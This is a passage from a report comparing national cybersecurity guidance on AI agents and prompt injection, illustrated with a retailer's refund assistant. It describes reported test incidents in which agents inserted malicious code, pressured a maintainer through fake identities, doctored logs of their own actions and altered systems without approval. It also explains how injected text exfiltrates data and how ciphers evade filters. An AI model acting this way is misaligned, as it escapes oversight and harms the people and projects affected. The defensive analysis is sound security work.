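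The NCSC's own summary, published in May and reprinted in the magazine New Business, sets a blunter test than the joint document. It says an organisation should not deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain. Before an organisation connects an agent to real data, the NCSC also wants it to decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Those people need the authority to intervene and an incentive to use it, because an employee whose manager counts every minute of downtime may hesitate to switch off a misbehaving refund agent.

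### Agents that act without an attacker

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, in response to several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

One set of incidents came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, a news report on the advice, researchers found 19 instances across 10 test runs in which agents took action involving real people or organisations. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes the most serious incident. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities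 to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human maintainer caught the attempt. Agents also edited records of their earlier activity to make it look harmless, and tried to use prompt injection against other automated systems.

The institute had turned off safeguards that normally come with the models and had given the agents open access to the internet, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often a retailer's support assistant would misbehave. They do show that a model can make a harmful tool call even when no attacker has manipulated it, and that somebody else's agent might send the retailer a hostile email.

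In July, after models in an OpenAI test had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Australia's ASD (2026) repeated that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* shows that ASD still encouraged organisations to explore AI for defending their networks. In August, after an agent had altered a gym's booking system without approval, ASD (2026) advised individuals to have a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with other people's services.

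The NCSC's interim advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. The journalist Graham Turner describes it in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. An organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then write down what the agent may do and which "red lines" it must never cross. The NCSC distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action beforehand, those in which people watch and can intervene, and those with no human review. At the retailer, an employee would approve every refund, watch refunds go out and be able to stop them, or not review them at all. Watching works only if the employee can keep up, but according to the joint guidance, agents may act faster than people can monitor them.

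The NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. It also notes that an important restriction in a prompt may disappear during a long task, because software may compress earlier parts of the exchange to fit within the amount of text the model can process. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but it also wants technical controls to back them up. For example, a refund limit enforced by the refund function still applies if the instruction about it is no longer in the text the model processes.

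### The sandbox and its limits

The NCSC advises running agents in a sandbox at all times. It sets out four levels of network restriction. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains these levels for small businesses. The right-hand column of the table adds how each level would affect an injection that tries to steal data.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Where an injected instruction could make it send data |
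|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Any address |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Those destinations, and anywhere they forward data |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | The model's provider |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model | Nowhere outside the sandbox |

The retailer's assistant needs to reach only the order database, the payment system and the model's service, so it could work at level 2 with three approved destinations. Heaton stresses that even a read-only agent may leak what it reads. If it can see private data, take in outside content and make outgoing connections, a prompt injection can make it visit a web address with the data attached. An approved list would prevent this as long as no listed site passes the data on, but removing the agent's write permission would not.

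These levels restrict the agent's own connections but do not cover everything that happens to its output. Even at level 4, an image address in a reply can leak a customer's details, because the customer's browser requests the image from outside the sandbox. The retailer therefore needs both the sandbox and the output checks from the previous section.

The interim advice has a similar scale for computing equipment, from an agent that shares a machine with other programs to one on separate hardware. The NCSC warns that an agent may find and exploit mistakes in its sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on their configuration. For especially risky work, it prefers an environment with no connections that the organisation has already loaded with the necessary tools and information.

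Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire as soon as practical. Turner describes a setup in which a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and another system, adds the credentials to each outgoing request. Because the model never sees them, an injection cannot make it reveal them. An injection can still make the model send a harmful request, and the proxy will add the credentials unless something checks the request first.

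The NCSC's other additions concern what happens when containment fails. It recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter, from the network and the sandbox as well as the agent's own transcript. Such logs would have helped in the institute's tests, where agents edited evidence of what they had done. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff are present, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. It also recommends making an agent's traffic traceable to its owner by outsiders, so that a website's operator knows whom to contact.

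Finally, an organisation should be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because requests it has already made can continue on other systems. The NCSC therefore recommends controls that can cut the agent's network access and its link to the model. For the retailer, a complete stop would also include suspending the refund tool and holding any refunds that the payment system has accepted but not yet paid.

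### Controls around the model

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, ASD turned to the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. ASD defines it as the layer that handles planning, tool use, output verification and coordination between agents. In the retailer's case, the harness includes the code that assembles prompts, gives the model a list of tools and decides whether to act on a tool call. By September, ASD had published separate guidance that it said explained how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD urges organisations to put controls in the harness.

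This agrees with David C's advice from the previous December. If nobody can fix the flaw in the model, the checks have to go where the model's output becomes an action. But controls in the harness are not always deterministic. A harness might use another model to verify the output, and an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too, a weakness the refund function does not have.

Many businesses buy an agent and its harness together and cannot inspect the harness. Heaton turns the NCSC's advice into questions for suppliers about which of the four network levels the agent runs at, whose identity it uses, what it logs, and how the customer can turn it off. Buyers concerned about untrusted output should also ask which component can refuse a tool call, and whether that component is ordinary code.

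Later in September, ASD issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, about agents and models that pursue aims their owners did not intend. In 2023 the agencies had started by warning about text that a stranger could hide in a bank transfer. Three years later they were also planning for agents that do harm unprompted. Some safeguards address both risks, such as a limit on refunds, which works the same way in either case. A filter that searches incoming emails for injections would not stop an agent that does harm unprompted.

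In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA issued practices for incidents involving rogue agents. The joint guidance of May had already recommended that organisations develop and rehearse procedures for detecting a compromised agent, containing it and recovering from the damage. NIST has also been working on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its proposal of August 2025 included separate overlays for assistants based on language models, for single agents and for groups of agents. A company that already uses the catalogue could use these overlays to add controls for its support assistant to its existing security programme. The Five Eyes agencies also want organisations to manage the risks of AI within their existing security programmes.

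## Guidance from France, Germany, standards bodies and Asia, and how the texts compare

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told organisations to stop language models from taking critical actions on their own, two years before the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on agents. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has mainly explained the flaw in the models and collected countermeasures. A British code of practice has become the basis of a European standard. All of this is advice rather than law, and the agencies differ on what a check on a model's output should achieve.

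### France's rules on automatic actions

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) contains 35 numbered recommendations for companies and government departments. It deals mainly with systems that summarise documents, answer questions from a document collection, chat with users or write code. The retailer's assistant can also request refunds, but much of the advice still applies because ANSSI also covers the plugins that connect a model to other applications.

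Recommendation R9 is the strictest. An organisation must configure its AI system so that it cannot carry out critical actions without a person's approval. ANSSI's examples of critical business actions are bank transactions, publishing content and anything with a physical effect on people. Its technical examples include changing network settings and creating users with special privileges.

ANSSI's argument for R9 holds even when there is no attacker. Most language models can give different answers to the same question, and they sometimes invent facts, so an organisation cannot be sure what will happen if other systems act on those answers. R9 therefore applies even to an assistant that reads only documents written by the company's own staff. Under the rule that David C of the United Kingdom's NCSC recommends, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, so that assistant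 could do anything the staff may do.

It is unclear whether R9 covers a £40 refund. A refund moves money, much as a bank transaction does. But ANSSI writes only that such actions "may be critical", and one mistaken refund would hardly threaten the retailer. The retailer could reasonably decide that a single refund is not critical but a batch of 500 is. R9 is a prohibition, but each organisation decides which actions it covers.

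In R27, which deals with attackers, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions that an AI system triggers in response to "uncontrolled inputs" such as emails or data from the internet. The retailer's assistant fits this description because anyone can send it an email and it may respond with a refund request. To follow R27, the retailer could have an employee approve every refund, or allow automatic refunds only up to a small amount. Asking the customer to sign in would satisfy David C's rule but perhaps not R27, because the retailer would still have no control over what a signed-in customer writes.

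Under R26, the organisation should document, approve, encrypt and log each connection between the AI system and other applications, and check that whoever uses the connection has permission. The retailer's payment system could then verify that a refund request came from the assistant and that the assistant may make such requests, but it would not detect that a hostile email had prompted this one.

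### What ANSSI's filters would catch

In R25, ANSSI recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs and limiting the length of responses, to prevent leaks of data or of the model itself. Input filters should block malicious queries and queries with no legitimate business purpose. Output filters should remove details of the model's internal workings and sensitive information, such as personal details or project references.

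A reply that contains a script but no personal details would pass these filters. ANSSI recognizes that output can carry an attack to another system, and describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a plugin and inserts malicious code into an email that the AI system has generated. But ANSSI does not ask developers in any of its 35 recommendations to encode output for the place where it will appear. The closest it comes is a reference in R33 to its separate guide on browser security.

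In R33, which covers services open to the public, ANSSI advises organisations to authenticate users, analyse all their queries, and check and validate responses before sending them. It does not specify whether a person or a program should check the responses. If an employee had to read every reply, the retailer would lose most of the benefit of the assistant, so it would probably automate the check and send only unusual replies to a person.

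ANSSI also advises training the model behind a public service only on public data. An organisation can restrict which users see the documents and records that the application fetches while answering a question, but it can't do the same for training data, because a neural network does not store that data in separate records. The retailer should therefore keep customers' orders in the database, where the look-up can check who is asking, and never train a model on them. An output filter might recognise a telephone number, but it would struggle to tell whether the number belongs to the customer reading the reply.

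R30 prohibits automatically running AI-generated code in the development environment or automatically committing it, which means adding it to the company's shared store of code. ANSSI also wants companies to use tools that find and fix flaws in the code, check that any software libraries it uses are harmless, and have people regularly check its quality. A coding agent that tests its own work by running it would break the rule against automatically running code, unless the company moved those tests to a separate, isolated environment.

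R31 goes further and strongly recommends that developers not use AI to write whole functions for critical parts of a program, such as encryption, access rights and the processing of sensitive data. The retailer's refund function checks who owns an order before paying out, so it probably counts as an access-rights module, and under R31 a person would write it. This makes sense because the function protects the retailer from errors in model output, and it would be a weaker protection if a model had written it and nobody had checked the code.

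Some of ANSSI's less striking recommendations would help a business that buys its assistant from a supplier. ANSSI advises checking what the product can access as soon as the company activates it, because the default settings may be too open (R35). It also advises checking again regularly, for example every month, because an update may change the settings. Another recommendation is to have a way to carry on without the AI system (R15). A retailer whose employees can still process refunds by hand can much more easily switch off an assistant that goes wrong.

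### Germany's account of the flaw

In July 2023, a month before the NCSC compared language models to beta software, BSI warned that indirect prompt injection was an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. In *Generative AI Models* (2024), BSI's general guide for companies and public authorities, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues attribute the flaw, as NIST and David C do, to the mixing of instructions and data. They warn that an instruction on a web page could lead an application to buy something or delete emails.

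One of their examples involves no tool calls. The developer of a paid game uploads a 20-page data sheet to a gaming forum. The middle of the sheet, where few people will read, contains an instruction for the language model to recommend the game as exciting and cheap. When some teenagers use a language model to search the forum for a new game, it recommends this one, although similar games are free. A lamp manufacturer could manipulate the retailer's assistant in the same way by adding a sentence to a product description. The assistant's recommendation would contain no code or secrets, so neither encoding nor a leak filter would stop it.

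In another example, a website solves mathematical problems that users type in ordinary language. The model writes a program to solve the problem, and the website runs the program and displays the result. An attacker words the input so that the model instead writes a program that encrypts the website's database or returns its contents. The website runs the model's code by design, so it needs a sandbox that cannot reach the database.

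The guide also explains how an attacker can prepare the invented-package attack that OWASP warns about. The attacker looks for common programming problems that nobody has solved, asks a model which packages would help, and notes any suggested packages that do not exist.

### Germany's countermeasures

The German guide by Alt and colleagues uses "should" when it strongly advises a measure or a comparable one, and "can" when a measure is optional. Organisations should give applications only the rights they need, and should set clear trust boundaries between the model, outside sources and any added functions. Operators can also make critical actions depend on the user's consent, for example with a confirmation button, whereas ANSSI requires a person's approval for such actions.

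The guide also suggests showing the person who approves an action the part of the input that led to the request. An employee who sees that a refund request came from a delivery note, rather than from the customer's complaint, has good reason to refuse it. Identifying the right passage is difficult. If the application asks the model, the answer is also untrusted output. The guide describes methods for measuring how much each word of the input contributed to an answer, but some of these need access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a model over the internet often does not have.

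The German guide covers output checking more broadly than the French one. It recommends filters for harmful or sensitive content and suggests automatically comparing answers with trusted sources. It also advises developers to consider text encoding to prevent "the unwanted code interpretation of JavaScript or Markdown elements". This is close to OWASP's advice, which the guide cites.

Like David C, Alt and colleagues doubt that a filter can anticipate every input. They add that people disagree about which outputs are acceptable, and that an attacker can ask the model to encode its output, which the filter may then not recognise. In the retailer's case, a filter that looks for postcodes would miss a postcode written backwards.

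The guide says people should review the output, and correct it if necessary, when mistakes could have critical consequences. BSI did this with the guide's English version, which it produced with the help of a language model. Staff first considered whether the model's operator might see anything confidential, and concluded that this did not matter because the German original was already public. They proofread the translation before publishing it. This kind of review is practical for a document that changes once a year, but much harder for an assistant that writes hundreds of replies a day.

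In November 2025 BSI published a guide to evasion attacks, which include prompt injection and other inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Paganini (2025) reports in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* that the guide is for developers and IT managers who use an existing model rather than train their own. The countermeasures include carefully written system prompts, filters and asking the user to confirm an action before the system takes it. BSI expects them to make attacks harder or reduce the damage. It warns that "currently there is no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

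The guide comes with a checklist. Hussain's *BSI*, a summary on the blog of the technology company ayedo, lists three measures from the basic set that BSI suggests as a starting point: limiting the actions the model can trigger to those the task needs, labelling the model's output and showing what it is based on, and separating instructions from data in the prompt. Only the first would still limit the harm once the model was following an attacker's instructions.

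According to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), from Deutscher Präventionstag, the German crime-prevention congress, BSI took the countermeasures from public sources and confirmed that existing tools or software libraries already included them. This shows that the measures are available to companies, but not that they work. BSI expects attacks to develop as quickly as the models do.

### The joint zero-trust principles

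BSI and ANSSI also wrote a joint paper, which ANSSI's list of publications, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates to 11 August 2025. It applies zero trust, an approach to security in which systems keep checking the identity and permissions of users and devices, even those inside the company's own network. The agencies warn against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of a system that an attacker may have compromised, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). They add that some risks may remain even if an organisation follows every principle.

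Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a policy catalogue at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, gives the paper's six headings:

- authentication and authorisation
- input and output restrictions
- sandboxing
- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence
- awareness

For the retailer, authentication and authorisation would include checking every refund request, even though it comes from the company's own assistant. Under the older approach, the payment system might accept any request from inside the network, including the assistant's. That would be a mistake, because text from outside the network influences the assistant. Threat intelligence means collecting information about current attacks, which a small retailer would probably leave to its supplier.

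ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary, highlights limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. In the presentation *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, BSI official Kühn (2025) calls blind trust in model output dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. Supervision is a looser requirement than the approval R9 requires, because an employee could supervise refunds by watching them go out without approving them.

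### From a British code to a European standard

The British government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security covers AI systems in general, including fraud detectors as well as language models. The government also commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which shows how different organisations might follow the code. One scenario is a small retailer with a chatbot that recommends products and tracks orders. The guide lists prompt injection and excessive agency among the threats, and refers readers to OWASP's list for more detail.

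A developer could follow this advice and still think about output too narrowly because of how the guide defines its terms. Sotiropoulos defines guardrails as rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour to keep it safe, reliable and within ethical or operational guidelines. The guide defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating "data or inputs" to remove errors and malicious content. This can include encoding a model's reply, since the reply is data for the browser that receives it. But a developer who thinks of sanitisation as a step before text reaches the model could easily overlook this.

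The government intended the code to become an international standard through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes 13 main principles and 72 more detailed ones, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. In December 2025 ETSI published a European standard, EN 304 223, under the same title. It builds on the British code and on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and the American agency CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that the standard includes indirect prompt injection among the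 risks specific to AI.

Becoming a European standard did not make the code compulsory. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no related European directive or regulation in its entry for the national version (*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). A retailer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The two would then need to agree on how to prove compliance. Sotiropoulos left proof of compliance out of the British guide because standards bodies have their own process for it.

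### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide in October 2024. Sotiropoulos lists both as references for organisations that follow the British code, so a company that works in Britain and Singapore can use them alongside the code.

Asian agencies have also signed European advice. South Korea's National Intelligence Service signed ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint risk analysis for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* names Singapore as another signatory. The analysis recommends assessing risks, mapping suppliers, monitoring systems continuously and protecting critical applications. These aims are general enough that an agency could support them without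 taking a position on specific controls, such as whether a person must approve a £40 refund.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the texts that give the most detailed advice on applications built around language models. A dash means that a text's main recommendations do not specifically mention the subject.

| | OWASP (2025) | David C, NCSC (December 2025) | Five Eyes guidance on agents (2026) | ANSSI (2024) | Alt and colleagues, BSI (2024) |
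|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for distrust | Anyone who influences the input can influence the output | Models cannot reliably tell data from instructions | Agents have wide access, and reliable tests are lacking | Answers are unpredictable, and input may be hostile | Models treat all text alike and may invent facts |
| Purpose of output checks | Safe execution | Limiting what a tool call can do | Mainly accuracy | Mainly preventing leaks | Safe execution, preventing leaks and accuracy |
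| Actions that need a person | High-impact actions | No fixed list | High-stakes actions, as designers or operators define them | All critical actions | Review advised for critical outputs; confirmation button optional |
| Filters or a second model | Puts checks in the receiving systems first | Less important than deterministic safeguards | Recommends injection filters and agents that check each other | Filters on input and output as an extra layer | Filters, with a warning that attackers can bypass them |
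| Generated code | Review it and verify its packages | – | – | No automatic execution or commits; none in critical modules | Warns of flaws, invented packages and applications that run code |
| Legal force | None | None | None | None | None |

As the row on output checks shows, two companies can both say they validate output and mean different things. Suppose the retailer's assistant writes three bad replies. One contains a script, another includes another customer's telephone number, and the third gives the returns period as 60 days when it is 30. OWASP's encoding would neutralise the script. ANSSI's filter might catch the telephone number. The Five Eyes advice to confirm important statements against several sources should expose the wrong returns period. Alt and colleagues mention a measure for each of the three, but cover encoding in less detail than OWASP. A retailer whose supplier promises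 "output validation" should ask which of these problems it addresses.

The agencies also disagree about automatic refunds. Suppose a customer has signed in and asks for £40 back on a broken lamp. David C's rule would let the assistant request the refund. The Five Eyes guidance would have the retailer start cautiously and give the assistant more freedom as confidence grows. R27 in the French guide points towards a strict limit or an employee's approval, because the request began with text that the retailer does not control. If the retailer handles 200 refunds a day and each approval takes a minute, approving them all would take more than three hours a day. That might be worthwhile for large refunds, provided that employees really check the requests. For small ones, a daily cap in code would limit the loss with almost no extra work.

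France's approach is closer to the others than its wording suggests. ANSSI writes "must not" where the Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to weigh impact, likelihood and reversibility, but an organisation has to do much the same weighing to decide which actions are critical. The advantage of the French wording is that, once this is done, a developer can turn a rule such as "no automatic refund above £100" into code, and nobody can relax it during a busy week without changing the program.

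The guidance differs more sharply on safeguards that rely on models. David C ranks deterministic safeguards above filters, but the Five Eyes guidance does not rank them. A company could therefore start following the Five Eyes guidance by buying a filter and adding a second agent, and still have no firm limit on what the first agent can do.

Adding a second model can help if the two models do different tasks. In the "dual LLM" design, which Hussain includes among BSI's countermeasures, one model reads untrusted text and another, with more privileges, is kept away from that text. The retailer's email reader would have no refund tool, and the model with the refund tool would never receive the email.

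Few of the texts explicitly call model output untrusted. OWASP did in 2023, when it told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user, and the Isle of Man's cyber agency tells companies to train their staff to treat output that way. The Franco-German warning against blind trust comes close to saying this. David C's account of the confusable deputy and the German guide's call for trust boundaries around the model both lead to the same conclusion. ANSSI's 2024 guide and the Five Eyes guidance only imply that output is untrusted, by limiting what a system may do.

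This difference in wording could affect what developers build. A developer who follows ANSSI's rules on automatic actions will think carefully about refunds, because a refund is obviously an action. Displaying a reply in the portal doesn't seem like an action, but the customer's browser may run any code the reply contains. The rule that output is untrusted covers both cases.

The agencies' guidance shares authors and sources, so the number of agencies that recommend caution is not strong evidence in itself. ANSSI signed the NCSC's 2023 guidelines for secure AI development, which later fed into the European standard. BSI worked on the same guidelines and on ANSSI's risk analysis. The French and German guides cite the same 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, and the German guide relies on OWASP for its advice on trust boundaries and encoding. If the reasoning in those few sources were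 wrong, most of the agencies would probably have made the same mistake.

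## The argument from how language models process text

The advice to distrust a model's output rests mainly on an argument about how models work. The argument does not depend on how often attacks succeed, so a good test result does not refute it. It has five steps:

1. The application joins its own instructions and any outside text into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in this process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.
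3. Whoever supplies part of the sequence may therefore control part of the output.
4. The output carries no record of which tokens influenced it.
5. The application should therefore trust the output no more than it trusts the least trusted text in the sequence.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the usual design as F(p || d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p followed by the data d. An attacker who supplies d can put instructions in it. David C of the NCSC says that when a model predicts text, "there is only ever 'next token'" inside it.

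A particular email might change one word of the reply or all of it, so "control" may be too strong a word for its effect. The argument holds even if control is only a possibility, because the retailer cannot tell from a reply how much the email shaped it.

The conclusion appears as a design rule in NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article from a security consultancy. In symbols:

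```
trust(output) ≤ min(trust(text 1), trust(text 2), ...)
```

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers a signed-in customer's question about a lamp, and the prompt includes public reviews of the lamp. The retailer trusts its own instructions fully, the customer somewhat and the reviewers not at all, so it should not trust the answer either. The rule applies even though most reviews are harmless. The answer remains untrusted if it goes into another model's prompt. NCC Group would permanently keep such output away from any model that can carry out sensitive operations. David C applies the same idea to permissions with a rule, borrowed from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it processes.

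The rule sets only an upper limit. A model that has processed nothing but trusted text can still give a wrong answer.

### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

According to David C, an instruction in a database is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this distinction. Some ARM processors similarly tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. Nothing comparable enforces the distinction in a prompt. Developers can mark the data, search it for injections or train a model to prioritise instructions, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

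A further difficulty, which better engineering may not remove, is that the assistant is supposed to act on outside text. The database only compares the letters in "Jones" with those in its records, whereas the retailer uses a language model to interpret the customer's email. A customer who writes "Please refund the lamp" is making a request that the assistant should act on, and it can do so only if the email can affect which tool it calls.

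### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write.

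The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy explains why checking file names would not have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, and some might legitimately use the compiler's own directory. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

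Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but would have none to give for the billing file without a right to that file. The retailer's refund function uses part of this idea by taking the customer's identity from the login.

Tymshare could fix its compiler because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging information, so a programmer could give each piece the right authority. A language model doesn't have separate code for the retailer's wishes and the customer's. It produces the refund request through one calculation over the whole prompt. David C therefore considers models "inherently confusable", whereas a classic confused deputy can be fixed. The retailer has to keep its own authority separate from the customer's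 in the code around the model.

### Measuring the separation

Models can learn to tell instructions from data to some extent, using markers, position and wording, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal definition. They treat a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x. The separation score is the average, over many such examples, of

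```
D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two cases. In the first case the extra request is in the data, and in the second it is in the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs, with the request at the join, would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built a test with 9,160 examples. In one, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and an extra request asks what a group of crows is called. When the request is in the passage, the word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered it instead of treating it as part of the text to be judged. The practical score is the share of examples in which the model does not answer the request when it is in the data, counting only those in which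 the model does answer it when it is among the instructions.

With no special precautions, the nine models scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, so it answered about 79 of every 100 such requests when they were in the data. The researchers then tried three remedies. The table gives averages for the seven models to which they could apply all three.

| Remedy | Separation score | Extra requests answered when among the instructions |
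|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several prompt templates | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training greatly improved separation but made the models worse at following legitimate requests. Llama 2 answered 83% of the requests in its instructions before the training and 17% after. GPT-4 avoided this trade-off. With a better prompt, its separation score rose to 95% and it followed more legitimate requests, though it still answered hundreds of questions in the data. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write much of the test.

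All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The test also used harmless questions, not attacks. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that experiments like theirs can never prove that existing techniques cannot separate instructions from data.

Developers mark each part of a conversation with a role tag, such as one for the user and another for text returned by a tool. In a later study, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise these roles from a model's internal activity. They put identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning.

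The classifier for reasoning gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation under the user's tag. The style of the passages therefore had far more effect inside the model than their tags did. This is a problem for defences that rely on tags, because anyone who writes an email controls its style, even though the application controls the tags. Ye and colleagues also found that injections succeeded more often when this confusion was greater.

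### Formal limits on filtering by meaning

If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a company might try to filter out the harmful results. Several proofs show that no filter can do this perfectly in general, but each depends on assumptions that matter to a business.

The oldest argument is that no filter can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Suppose a filter has to block every program that would delete the retailer's order records and let every other program through. For any calculation that might run forever, someone could write a program that performs it and then deletes the records. That program is harmful only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every case. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues,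 2023) applies a general form of this result, Rice's theorem, to filters on language models.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that a model can produce any finite string of characters. They show that a perfect filter then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do harm when run. Any filter that blocks all of those programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

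Real models have a maximum output length, so the assumption does not hold for them. Their forbidden outputs form a finite list, which means a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. An infinite number of possible mistakes also does not mean that mistakes are common. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that its filter works well on ordinary traffic, but not promise that it will be perfect for every policy.

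The same authors prove that a monitor can stop exactly the harmful actions when a program attempts them, even though no filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will do something harmful. The company has to specify the forbidden actions, and the monitor has to see every action and be able to block it. The refund function works this way because it never has to interpret the model's text. Output encoding also avoids having to identify harmful scripts, since it stops every script from running.

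Glukhov and colleagues give another proof that also covers outputs of limited length. In it, a user asks the model to encode its answer with a cipher that the filter cannot reverse. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter cannot separate the two with certainty and must block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply the cipher correctly and that the recipient can reverse it. A browser cannot reverse an attacker's private cipher, so a script encoded this way would not run on the retailer's portal. But the result is relevant to filters meant to stop customer details from leaking, because the attacker can decode those details.

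*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to establish a different kind of limit. An attacker hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that takes little computing to create but a set amount to open. A powerful model opens the puzzle and complies with the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. This matters because companies usually want a filter to be cheaper to run than the model it protects.

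The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and shows only that some model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of the model they construct may be contrived. They also prove that output filters can fail even with more computing power than the model, but this proof uses a specially constructed model and a definition of harm chosen to go with it. Neither result shows that a filter would fail on the model the retailer uses.

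### People can be deceived too

Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still let them spend money. Why should a model have less authority than a new employee?

NCC Group compares a model to an overconfident intern whom outsiders can easily influence. Training the intern may help, but the company protects its money by denying the intern access to it and sending payments through a financial controller. On this view, companies should limit the authority of models as they already do with people who are easy to deceive.

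The analogy does not support the lowest-trust rule in its strictest form, though. Shops let assistants refund £40 because a stranger says a lamp is broken. They accept some fraud because checking every claim would cost more. A retailer could reasonably make the same choice for a model, as long as code limits the total refunded. The limit should probably be lower than for a group of employees, because wording that deceives a model once may work in every conversation it handles, whereas a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next.

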